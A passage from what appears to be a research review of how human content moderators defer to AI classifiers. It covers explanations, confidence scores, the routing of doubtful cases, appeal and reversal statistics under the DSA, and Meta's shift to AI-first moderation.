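Half of GPT-3's one-sided explanations also supported the wrong verdict, while only 10% of the posts at Snapchat carried one. A higher share of errors produces more mistakes in total, but it does not make each false explanation more convincing. Snapchat's moderators also had hundreds of posts to notice the errors in, while Wang's participants had only one post.

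The two experiments changed too many things at once to show which cause matters most. To find out, researchers would have to give working moderators free-text explanations of the same false flags that Snapchat's moderators saw with tags. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free text to structured explanations to make moderators more accurate on complex posts. This might help, but Wang's results are a good reason to test it on false flags first.

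### Arguments for both verdicts

If one-sided explanations mislead people, a platform could show the case for each verdict. When Wang's participants saw GPT-3's arguments on both sides, their average ratings stayed close to those of people who had seen no explanation. The false argument no longer skewed the average, but the true one also mostly stopped helping. Judged by these averages, two-sided explanations had little benefit over no explanation and gave people more to read.

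An average can also stay the same when people change their judgments in opposite directions. The verdicts on many tweets still changed when both plain explanations appeared together. Fewer changed with the step-by-step pair, but that pair averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the plain pair. Of the 300 people who received the longer pair, 69 never scrolled far enough to read all of it. Excluding them reduced the number of changed verdicts further, though people who scroll to the end may simply be more careful.

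The experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues on reporting illegal posts gives stronger support for showing both sides. When the AI was wrong, 74% of people who saw arguments about several laws chose the right one, compared with 46% of those who saw a single highlighted law, even though the AI still gave the wrong law the stronger arguments. The gain was largest when the wrong law closely resembled the right one. It was much smaller when the wrong law was irrelevant, because few people chose an irrelevant law anyway.

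When the AI was right, 86.7% of choices were correct with a single suggestion and 82% with two-sided arguments, a difference that may be due to chance. If it is real, the better display depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is *q*, two-sided arguments gain 28 × (1 − *q*) percentage points from cases where the AI is wrong and lose 4.7 × *q* from cases where it is right, so they lead to more correct choices overall when *q* is below about 86%. When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with two-sided arguments and 204 with a single suggestion.

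These errors were about which law an illegal post had broken. The AI never labeled a harmless post illegal, so the experiment does not show whether two-sided arguments help people reject a false flag.

A system could also give only the reasons why its answer might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of AI assistance outside moderation, cites earlier experiments in which such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance more than explanations supporting the answer. It proposes showing them when a user's trust in the AI is high, which would spare people from reading objections to every answer.

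### Who bears the cost of an explanation

Explanations can affect moderators in ways that accuracy does not measure. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, asked 283 crowdworkers, about half of them Asian, to review 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate, six of them wrongly. One group saw no explanation. Another saw a saliency map, which highlights the words that most influenced the classifier. A third saw a counterfactual, a slightly edited tweet that the classifier would not flag. For example, the counterfactual for "Old people are slugs" might be "Old people are slow."

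Among participants shown counterfactuals, negative feelings rose during the task by an average of 4.1 points for Asian participants and 1.7 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 30. Asian participants also finished faster, in 257 seconds on average compared with 349. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a platform could therefore save money by assigning hateful posts to the people most hurt by them.

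After the task, people who had seen counterfactuals also agreed more with biased statements about Asian people than people who had seen no explanation. The researchers suspect that the classifier's verdict can imply that an edited tweet is acceptable when it is still insulting. Saliency maps reduced discomfort overall, perhaps because people could look at a few marked words without reading the whole tweet.

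The evidence on accuracy is poor. Nguyen and colleagues report that people were significantly more accurate with saliency maps than with counterfactuals, but the averages, 47.6% and 46.5%, are too close together to match the reported effect size. Both are below the 50% that people would have scored by accepting every flag. The main results include no significant gain in accuracy over having no explanation. The findings on discomfort and speed are more consistent, though they come from many comparisons with *p*-values between 0.012 and 0.045, so one or two may be due to chance.

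### Explanations from newer models

Newer models write better prose, but developers often still ask them to justify a decision they have already made. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* has its models decide on a post first, then asks for exact quotations from the policy and two or three sentences justifying the decision. The quotations help a moderator check the model's account of the rule, but the prompt doesn't ask for reasons to doubt the decision. Unlike GPT-3 in Wang's experiment, these models justify their own decisions, so they argue for a wrong one only when they have misjudged the post.

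When a model misjudges a post, its explanation may still be easy to read. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators who had helped build the test dataset rated a language model's explanations of suspected hate speech. Explanations of false flags scored lower for content but could be just as readable, and some included irrelevant details or exaggerated how toxic the text was. A moderator who sees the explanation before judging the post may find the irrelevant details harder to spot.

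An explanation could instead tell the moderator what the classifier overlooked. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model to do this. They define the value of extra information as

value = best expected result with the recommendation and the information − best expected result with the recommendation alone.

Suppose 60% of a classifier's flags are right. A moderator who knows nothing else does best by accepting them all and is right 60% of the time. Now suppose the model adds a note to half of the flagged posts that the author is quoting someone. Only 30% of the posts with the note break the rule, compared with 90% of the rest. A moderator who rejects the flags with the note and accepts the others is right 80% of the time, a gain of 20 percentage points. A sentence that only restates why the classifier flagged the post produces no such gain, however well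 written it is. Guo and colleagues report that information chosen for the gain it offers improved people's decisions in a preregistered moderation experiment.

Background information can help in the same way. Snapchat's moderators said that in their regular work they were most often unsure because of slang, unknown words and missing cultural context. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) gave Indonesian and German participants model-written notes on Korean culture to help them judge Korean hate speech. The whole system reached 78% accuracy, but it also cut the human workload by 83.6%, so the accuracy reflects the software's decisions as well as the participants' use of the notes.

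Even background information can influence people's judgments. Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-3 for the context of each tweet without mentioning hatefulness. Its answers lowered the average rating of harmless tweets from 3.16 to 2.82 and led people to rate a number of hateful tweets as harmless. GPT-3 had only the tweet and a few examples, so it had to guess at the context or summarise the tweet. *LLM-C3MOD* retrieves outside information before the model writes its notes, which gives moderators something they can check.

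## Confidence scores, and the choice of which cases people review

A confidence score rates a flag with a number instead of explaining it. A platform can show moderators the score, as Google did with the line graphs in its first video tool, so that they know when to doubt the classifier. It can also hide the score and use it to choose which posts moderators see. Both uses depend on how closely the scores track the classifier's mistakes.

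### What a score of 90% should mean

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. If it flags 1,000 posts with a score of 90%, about 900 of them should break the rule. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, give a standard measure of the mismatch. It sorts the items into bins by score and adds up the gaps:

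calibration error = sum over all bins of (*n* / *N*) × |average score − share right|

Here *n* is the number of items in a bin and *N* is the total. Suppose a classifier gives 600 flags a score of 90%, and 540 of them are correct. It gives another 400 a score of 70%, and 240 of those are correct. The first bin has no gap and the second has a gap of 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 10, or 4 points.

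Confidence scores can become poorly calibrated when a platform uses a classifier on material unlike its training data. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and ran it on Reddit comments. Of the comments it scored at 0.93 or above, only 58% were toxic. A moderator who read those scores as probabilities would expect at most 7 in every 100 of these comments to be harmless, but 42 were.

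Calibration is also an average, so a well-calibrated classifier can still handle one group of posts badly. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 flags scored at 90% concern a slur that its targets have reclaimed. If the classifier is wrong about 100 of those and right about all the other flags, its 90% score is accurate overall, but only a third of its flags on the reclaimed slur are correct. Kivlichan and colleagues warn of high-confidence mistakes on reclaimed words and on posts that argue against abuse.

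Developers can also ask a language model to rate its own confidence, but the rating may be of little use. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, had a small open model label 898 conversations from GitHub, a site for software projects, and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Checking every label with a confidence below 7 would have found none of the model's errors, and the best cutoff, 9, would have found only 14% of them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success with a fact-checking model. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

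A perfectly calibrated score may not help anyone find errors. If 2.5% of comments are toxic, a classifier that gives every comment a score of 2.5% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help moderators choose which comments to check. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports a milder case in a model called Laya. Its confidence was a weak guide to which of its decisions were right, even on a dataset where it did well on a standard measure of probability quality. The most confident decisions of another model, Jev, were consistently more accurate than its decisions as a whole.

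### Scores on the moderator's screen

A visible score should shift a moderator's effort from flags that are probably right to doubtful ones. This saves time, but wrong flags with high scores then get the least scrutiny. A moderator with ten seconds per post has good reason to skim a flag scored at 98%, since a calibrated classifier would be wrong about only one such flag in 50. If the classifier is as badly calibrated as Lai's was on Reddit, a moderator who skims will miss far more mistakes than they expect.

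Few experiments show confidence scores to moderators. *How do you feel?* (2023) showed people hate-speech decisions with the machine's confidence, but it measured how much they valued the decisions, not how they would have moderated the posts. The toxicity experiment by Carton, Mei and Resnick came closer, finding that crowdworkers moved towards a classifier's estimate that was usually wrong. But it compared giving people an estimate with giving them none, so it cannot show what a number adds to a flag alone.

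The closest direct test is in fact-checking. Jain and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Nine groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output, and a tenth group worked without AI help. A confidence score appeared as a band and a percentage, such as "low (65%)". The main analysis covers 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less.

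When the AI's verdict on these sentences was wrong, people who saw it with the confidence score did worse than people who worked unaided (*p* = 0.042), so low scores did not reliably keep people from being misled. People who saw the verdict alone also did worse than unaided people, but not significantly, so it is unclear whether adding the score lowered performance further. Participants saw no sentence with a confidence above 75%, so they had no high scores to compare the low ones with.

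In a later round, when practice had made the participants more accurate, the fullest display (verdict, reasoning and score) lowered their accuracy below the unaided level. Working moderators have much more practice than these crowdworkers, which is a reason to test such a display on them before adopting it.

Lowering every score to make people more careful would have its own drawback. In both experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), understating an AI system's confidence led people to rely on it too little, so it improved their accuracy less.

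### Sending the doubtful comments to people

Platforms often send moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores. Kivlichan and colleagues compared this with sending the comments about which the classifier is least certain. If *p* is the classifier's estimate of the chance that a comment is toxic, its uncertainty is

*u* = *p*(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* is 0.5. Of three comments scored 0.97, 0.52 and 0.04, toxicity routing sends the first to a moderator before the others. Uncertainty routing starts with the second, which the classifier can barely place on either side. In both cases, the classifier's verdict stands for every comment that nobody reviews.

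The researchers tested the two strategies in a simulation. They trained several classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on a million comments from about 50 news sites. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments and 2.5% of the news comments were toxic. The simulated moderator could review between 0.1% and 20% of all comments.

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would otherwise have got wrong. It feeds directly into the accuracy of the classifier and the moderator together:

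joint accuracy = classifier's accuracy + review share × review efficiency

If a classifier alone labels 92% of comments correctly, human review can raise that figure. If moderators review 10% of the comments and correct the wrong labels they find on 40% of those, joint accuracy is 92% + 0.1 × 40%, or 96%.

A classifier that labeled every news comment harmless would be about 97.5% accurate, so Kivlichan and colleagues preferred AUROC to accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. They calculated it with the moderator's corrections included.

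By that measure, uncertainty routing performed best at every review share. On Wikipedia comments, changing the routing helped more than any change of classifier. Uncertainty routing raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. It raised joint AUROC by only about 0.01, but the classifiers alone already scored about 0.97 out of 1, which left little room for improvement.

Toxicity routing did better than uncertainty routing when moderators could review more comments. The classifiers wrongly flagged harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones, so moderators who could read most of the flagged comments found most of the errors. On the news comments, toxicity routing became more efficient once moderators reviewed about 2% of comments, for classifiers with standard training. On Wikipedia comments, it gave higher joint accuracy once they reviewed more than about 10%. The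 paper's claim that uncertainty routing is consistently better therefore holds for AUROC but not for accuracy.

Platforms may also care more about some errors than others. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* simulated hate-speech review and ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness combined with their engagement in the first ten minutes. This puts the posts that the most people are about to see at the front of the queue, even if the classifier's confidence is high.

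How often a careful moderator should reverse flags depends on which cases they are sent. If the scores are calibrated, they should reverse about 50% of flags on comments scored near 0.5 and about 3% on those scored 0.97. Under uncertainty routing, moderators see only the cases the classifier is unsure about, so they never see its confident mistakes. The false flags on the reclaimed slur, all scored at 0.9, would take effect without anyone reading the posts.

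### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Kivlichan and colleagues assumed that the simulated moderator was always right, which they acknowledge is a simplification. It also removes deference from the calculation.

In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 uncertain items, 400 have wrong machine labels. A perfect reviewer would fix all 400. A reviewer who follows the machine on 30% of the wrong labels would fix 280. If this reviewer also overturns 5% of the 600 right labels, that adds 30 new mistakes and leaves a net gain of 250. Assuming perfect review would therefore overstate the benefit by 60%.

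In general, if *e* is the share of wrong labels in the queue, *f* the share of those that the reviewer fixes and *s* the share of right labels that the reviewer spoils, then

net gain per item = *e* × *f* − (1 − *e*) × *s*.

Review does more good than harm only when *e* is greater than *s* / (*f* + *s*), which is 6.7% for this reviewer. The last row of the table shows the result when the same reviewer works through a queue of confident flags.

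| Queue of 1,000 labels | Wrong labels fixed | Right labels spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 wrong, perfect reviewer | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 400 wrong, fallible reviewer | 280 | 30 | 250 |
| 40 wrong, fallible reviewer | 28 | 48 | −20 |

This seems to strengthen the case for uncertainty routing, because a fallible reviewer does more good where the classifier is often wrong. But this reasoning assumes that people are as reliable on uncertain items as on clear ones, and items that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too.

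*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) measured this with 198 crowdworkers, who judged whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. A single volunteer classifies 96% of such photographs correctly, but the study used only those that an AI model had deferred to people because its confidence was low. When participants could not see the model's answer, they were correct on 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had misclassified. At those rates, people reviewing the queue of 1,000 labels above would fix 202 wrong labels and spoil 202 right ones, leaving the number of errors unchanged.

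In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI alone was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. The researchers sent people the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and it was wrong about 39.5% of those. Perfect reviewers would therefore have raised overall accuracy to about 93.5%. The majority vote of unaided crowdworkers raised it to 89.3%, a little over a quarter of the possible gain. Crowdworkers who could consult the AI's search results and quotations, but not its verdict, raised it to 91.3%.

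Sending people more sentences would not have closed the gap. Crowdworkers were less accurate than the AI across the whole set, and the combination beat the AI alone only when people handled sentences with confidence scores below about 74%.

### Telling people that the machine is unsure

A platform that sends an uncertain case to a person must decide what to tell that person about it. Bondi and colleagues showed each participant 80 deferred photographs in four ways: with no message, with the model's prediction, with a note that the model had deferred, or with both.

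The note alone worked best. Participants were right 61.9% of the time with it and 58.4% with no message, perhaps because they concentrated harder on cases they knew were difficult. Showing the model's prediction without the note raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points where the model was right, but lowered it by 8.7 points where the model was wrong, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. The prediction also had more influence on people who were unsure. Agreement with the model rose by 11.6 points for low-confidence judgments and by 4.5 points for high-confidence ones.

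Two features of the design probably exaggerated the harm. Participants had practised on ten photographs, nine of which the model got right, so they had reason to trust it too much when they judged the test set, where it was right only half the time. The researchers had also chosen the test photographs to produce that 50% rate. Among all the photographs that the model deferred, it was right on 57.7%, and at that rate the same shifts would lower accuracy by 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 in the test.

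Telling people that the machine has no answer can backfire in other settings. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with a system that could show some predictions about a case and withhold others. Withholding unreliable predictions partly offset the harm from wrong ones, but clinicians who knew the system had abstained missed significantly more. They may have read a missing prediction as a "no", much as a video moderator might assume an unmarked stretch is harmless.

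*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) generalises the idea. Its software chooses what information a person sees in each case, but the person always makes the decision.

### Choosing in advance where the classifier may act

People can instead judge the classifier before it acts and limit it to the kinds of post it handles well, which Lai and colleagues call conditional delegation. A person writes keyword rules, and the system reports a comment only if it contains one of the keywords and the classifier also calls it toxic. The keyword "you" would be useless on its own, but it worked well on Wikipedia comments when combined with their classifier, because the classifier could usually tell a personal attack from an ordinary use of the word.

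The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers to stand in for moderators. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, like those the classifier was trained on, and half with Reddit comments, which were new to it. Each person searched the comments for words, looked at the results and submitted at least ten rules. Nobody told them how accurate the classifier was. They earned a bonus for toxic comments that their rules reported and lost part of it for harmless ones.

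Within each half, one group wrote keyword rules without a classifier, much as Reddit's moderators do with a tool called AutoModerator. The other three groups saw the classifier's label on each comment. One saw only the labels, another also saw the words that led to each label, and the last saw those words plus a list of the 15 words the classifier relied on most often.

On both sites, the classifier was more precise when it acted only within people's rules than when it acted on everything. Delegating this way was also more precise than using plain keywords on Wikipedia comments, but not on Reddit, where the classifier was too weak for good rules to compensate.

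The list of 15 words helped people write rules faster, but it did not help them write better ones. On Reddit, rules from people who had the list were collectively less precise than rules from people who saw only the labels. Lai and colleagues suspect that the list led people to choose common words with low precision, including a swear word that signals abuse fairly well on Wikipedia but often appears in harmless Reddit comments. The effect resembles anchoring on a suggested label, except that here people adopted the machine's suggestions about which words to look for.

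Conditional delegation replaces thousands of judgments about single comments with about ten judgments about which comments the classifier should handle. Moderators don't see the individual flags, so those flags can't sway them. However, a bad rule causes the same mistake on every comment it covers, and nobody corrects those mistakes unless the community reviews the reported comments. The rules also miss toxic comments that contain none of the keywords. The researchers accepted this because false alarms waste volunteer moderators' limited time. When they let a version of their classifier report comments in one Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

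Some people can learn where a classifier fails. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, gave crowdworkers selected examples of an AI system's answers to questions, with feedback on each. About half of them worked out where the system made errors. Those people performed better afterwards, though they may have been more capable to begin with.

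### Limited reviewers and rare violations

Facebook receives about 60 billion posts a month and has about 15,000 reviewers, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). That is about 4 million posts per reviewer each month. With fixed score thresholds, the review queue overflows at busy times, while at quiet times reviewers could handle posts that the thresholds exclude. Lykouris and Weng propose an algorithm that sends a post to review only when the expected harm from leaving the decision to the classifier exceeds the harm from the delay that the post would add to the queue. Their model assumes that reviewers judge posts correctly. The algorithm learns from reviewers' decisions, so deference to the classifier would also distort its later choices about which posts to send.

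Every routing rule also changes how often moderators encounter a violation. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, 2.7% broke a rule. A moderator who reviews the flagged posts would find violations in 38% of them, while one who audits the rest would find violations in 0.3%, or about one post in 350.

Moderators will come to expect the mix of violations and harmless posts that they usually see. If an ambiguous post's wording is twice as common in violations as in harmless posts, the post has a 95% chance of being a violation in a queue where 90% of posts are violations, but an 18% chance in a queue where 10% are. Moderators can reasonably judge the same post differently in the two queues, but their expectations will mislead them if the platform changes its routing without telling them.

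Rare violations may also be easier to miss. In laboratory searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of bags, people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Reading posts is a different task, and it is unclear how strongly the effect applies to moderators. If it does apply, it would most weaken the audits of unflagged content that platforms need to find violations that their classifiers miss.

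The GitHub project by Rahman and colleagues gives some idea of how much the mix of cases can matter, though it was not an experiment on reviewers. The researchers trained a second model to find conversations that the first had probably mislabelled, using scores for features such as rising tension and subtle criticism. In tests on the 898 conversations, 22% of which were toxic, the second model caught 69% of the first model's errors, and about two-thirds of the labels it picked out were wrong. The researchers then ran both models on 124,757 new conversations, only 0.76% of which were toxic. The second model picked out 1,874 labels (1.5%), and two of the researchers reviewed them and changed 169 (9%).

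The fall from two-thirds to 9% does not show that the reviewers deferred, because the first model made far fewer errors per thousand conversations in the new collection, so more of the labels that the second model picked out would have been right. However, the reviewers saw the first model's label and explanation beside each conversation, which could explain some of the fall. They did not simply accept the usual answer of non-toxic, since 155 of their 169 changes were from non-toxic to toxic. They also checked 5,000 of the labels that the second model had not picked out and found only 11 errors, but deference could have lowered that count too, because their task there was to say whether the model's label was correct.

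## What platforms' reversal and appeal figures show

According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. These totals do not measure how often people correct classifiers, because they combine decisions made by classifiers with decisions made by moderators and leave out mistakes that nobody contested.

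### Where a platform can count errors

If a moderator confirms a classifier's flag on a post and the platform removes it, the platform can count errors at the first review, on appeal, or by auditing a sample of removals.

| Rate | How to calculate it | What it reveals about deference | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection at first review | Flags rejected ÷ flags reviewed | Most direct, but only if someone knows how many flags were wrong | Rarely published |
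| Reversal on appeal | Removals undone ÷ removals appealed | Indirect, because it concerns the second reviewer and depends on who appeals | Large platforms, in their DSA reports; YouTube also reports it separately |
| Error in an audit | Wrong removals ÷ removals sampled | Little, unless the platform separates automatic removals from those a moderator confirmed | Meta, since late 2025 |

Google's 2022 video test is one of the few sources for the first rate: moderators accepted 35% of the hints.

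*Crossmod* (Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2019) describes a smaller and older example from Reddit, a tool that flags comments by learning from past removals in many communities. In a simulation of live conversations from two communities with more than 10 million subscribers each, four moderators reviewed comments the tool had scored. They said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged. Of those comments, 98.3% were still online.

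The communities' moderators may never have seen those comments, in which case the tool found violations that people had missed. Or the moderators may have seen the comments and left them up, and the four reviewers were stricter because someone had asked them to judge. The agreement rate is consistent with both explanations, and four people are too few to show how moderators in general respond to flags.

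### Why an appeal rate cannot be read directly

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly, and that 20% of the users who broke no rule appeal, compared with 2% of the rest, because they have more reason to complain. That makes 1,000 appeals against wrong removals and 1,900 against right ones, or 2,900 in all. If the reviewers who handle appeals correct every error and restore nothing else, they reverse 34% of the appealed decisions. If they correct only half of the errors, they reverse 17%.

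The 17% reversal rate alone could mean that the platform made few mistakes or that reviewers often deferred to the classifier. Reviewers who made no errors would also reverse 17% if the platform had made about 2,040 wrong removals instead of 5,000.

In general, if reviewers never restore a post that broke the rules, the reversal rate on appeal is

*R* = *f*·*e*·*a* / (*e*·*a* + (1 − *e*)·*b*),

where *e* is the share of removals that are wrong, *a* is the share of wrong removals that users appeal, *b* is the share of right removals that they appeal, and *f* is the share of appealed errors that reviewers correct. Only *f* measures how well the reviewers do, and platforms publish *R*. The rate can also change because of the appeal form. If the form becomes harder to find and only 10% of wrongly treated users get through, while the others appeal as before, perfect reviewers will reverse 21%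 instead of 34%.

A platform could work out *f* by drawing a random sample of removals, having people judge them again without seeing the first decision, and noting which users had appealed. That would provide *e*, *a* and *b*, which the platform could combine with the published reversal rate to calculate *f*. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the sample.

Dividing reversals by all removals, as TikTok does, makes a platform look more accurate when its appeal reviewers defer more to the original decisions. Suppose 5% of removals are mistakes and reviewers see a fifth of those mistakes on appeal. This method gives an error rate of 1% if they correct every mistake they see and 0.5% if they uphold half of them.

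### Appeals in Europe

The same problem applies to the 30% reversal rate in Europe. Suppose, as in the example, that wrongly treated users are ten times as likely to appeal as others. If appeal reviewers correct every error, a 30% reversal rate implies that about 4% of the original decisions were wrong. If they uphold half of the errors, the same rate implies that about 13% were wrong.

The DSA also requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. The first reports on a common template were due at the end of February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, and the largest platforms must now file twice a year. The European Commission notes that the template makes it easy to compare how many decisions platforms take. Error rates are harder to compare because platforms can measure them differently.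 If one counts overturned decisions and another audits a sample, they could report 1% and 5% for identical work.

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Outside reviewers have less reason to protect the platform's first decision, so the gap between the platforms' own reversal rate of 30% and this 52% might suggest that platforms' reviewers uphold too many mistakes.

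It is weak evidence for that, because the two groups of cases differ. People who take a dispute to an outside body probably have stronger cases on average, and some have already lost an appeal to the platform. Not all the disputes concern removals. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), that body also accepts disputes about potentially violating content that a platform left up. A fair comparison would have both groups of reviewers judge the same cases independently.

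### When YouTube removed the first reviewer

YouTube regularly publishes figures on appeals and reinstatements, and those from 2020 give some idea of what moderators contribute at first review. When the pandemic reduced its review staff, the company let its classifiers remove more videos without a person checking them first. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), it removed more than 11 million videos in the second quarter, and users appealed fewer than 3% of the removals. YouTube reinstated 50% of the appealed videos that quarter, up from 25% in the first.

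This is what one would expect if moderators had previously been rejecting many false flags. But YouTube had also chosen to remove too much rather than too little in some policy areas, so the classifiers were probably making more false flags than before. It had also assigned extra staff to appeals, who may have corrected more of the errors that reached them. In the formula, *e* and *f* could both have risen. The doubling is therefore better evidence that unchecked removals contained many mistakes than it is of what share moderators would have caught.

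### Mistakes that people confirmed

Reversal rates hide the order in which people and machines judged a post. The Oversight Board's decisions often describe it.

In 2021 a Facebook user posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional Indigenous North American form of woven beadwork. The belt was about the unmarked graves reported at a former residential school for Indigenous children, and its title included the phrase "Kill the Indian", from an old slogan for forced assimilation. Meta's automated systems flagged the post as possible hate speech. A moderator agreed, and Meta removed it. The user appealed, and a second moderator upheld the removal. Meta recognised the mistake only after the Oversight Board selected the case, according to the Board's *Wampum belt* decision (2021).

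The first moderator may have deferred to the flag and the second to the removal, or both may have read the title literally. In Meta's appeal statistics, the second moderator's decision would have counted as upholding the first.

An automated system can also spread a person's mistake. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have judged to break its rules, and its software removes matching copies. One bank wrongly included a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating someone on the ground. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 215 users appealed removals of the cartoon and 98% of them won, yet Meta left the image in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board. In that case, the software had removed a post that was 16 months old, and Meta had at first upheld the removal.

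With a 98% reversal rate, human reviewers corrected the removals for about 210 users, but each reviewer restored only one copy while the software went on removing others. For a matching bank, the important figure is how many successful appeals it takes before someone checks the banked image itself.

The Board chooses its cases, so they can't show how often moderators confirm a machine's mistake. But they do show that a second human review is not always independent, even when a different person does it.

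### Meta's audits

Auditing a sample of decisions avoids the bias that comes from only some users choosing to appeal. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company samples content it has acted on, has people label each item as violating or not, and estimates the share that broke a rule. The labellers sometimes make mistakes, so Meta may have two people review an item and a third settle any disagreement.

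Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. That figure is smaller because it counts the same mistakes as a share of all content. Meta removed less than 1% of all content that quarter, and about a tenth of those removals were wrong.

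The audit covers the combined work of classifiers and moderators, so even an accurate figure doesn't show what the moderators added. Suppose moderators confirm every correct flag and 91% of the resulting removals are right. If 60% of the flags were right before review, the moderators must have rejected about 85% of the false ones, but if 90% were right, the moderators rejected only about 11% of the false ones. To tell these situations apart, Meta would have to publish the precision of its flags before review as well as the precision of the removals.

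Meta does not say whether the labellers can see the original decision, which could influence their own. Even if they cannot, those who know that the sample contains only content Meta acted on have a reason to expect violations. Including posts that moderators left alone would weaken that expectation.

Changes in labelling can also shift the results. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the estimated prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and review workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence. Unless some people label the same samples without seeing the AI's output, mistakes that the AI shares with the enforcement systems could go uncounted.

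A quarterly average can also hide short failures. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled its false positives for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. If wrong removals doubled for one day out of 92, the quarter's total would rise by only about 1%.

A platform can reduce its mistakes by removing less content. Social Media Today made this objection to Meta's 2025 figures, pointing out that Meta's proactive action against bullying and harassment had dropped by 20%. A higher threshold for flagging can raise precision even if moderators are no better at spotting false flags.

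### Replacing the reviewer at Meta

Meta (2026) announced in March that it will rely less on outside contractors to review flagged content as it moves to AI-first enforcement over the next few years. In one early test, an AI system caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. Meta said people would still make the final decision on high-risk matters, including appeals against disabled accounts.

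The Financial Times later reported that large language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays this report and adds that the models could handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. Accounts of the report disagree about when the models replaced the first half of requests, with The Decoder giving 2025 and Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* giving 2026.

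Meta told the Financial Times that its language models make 13% fewer errors than people and find 10% more real violations, and a spokesperson repeated the figures to the Guardian in November. The figures come from tests Meta has run since March, which Ekonomichna Pravda describes as preliminary. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the figures.

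Some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the company was introducing the models too quickly, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejects this criticism and denies that it is introducing the models to save money, although the newspaper reported that the change could save billions of dollars a year.

Employees who spoke anonymously to the Guardian described "skeleton teams" and said the systems misunderstood context, particularly in languages other than English. One said that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anyone who could help (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Harrison Dupré writes that staff cuts left some teams with two-thirds or half of their former staff, while Infobae says that some shrank to a half or a third. Meta replied that its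 rules apply equally to everyone and that users can appeal.

The employees can speak reliably about staffing and about how hard it is to get a mistake fixed. They are less able to say whether the overall error rate has risen, because they would hear complaints about wrongful removals even if the models were more accurate than the reviewers they replaced. Outside counts are also weak evidence of the error rate. Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The count may have risen because more people had heard of the group, and a recorded incident does not prove that the decision was wrong or that AI made it. Across all platforms, the group had documented responses in only 98 of the 296 cases where users reported appealing, and it did not know whether a person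 had written them.

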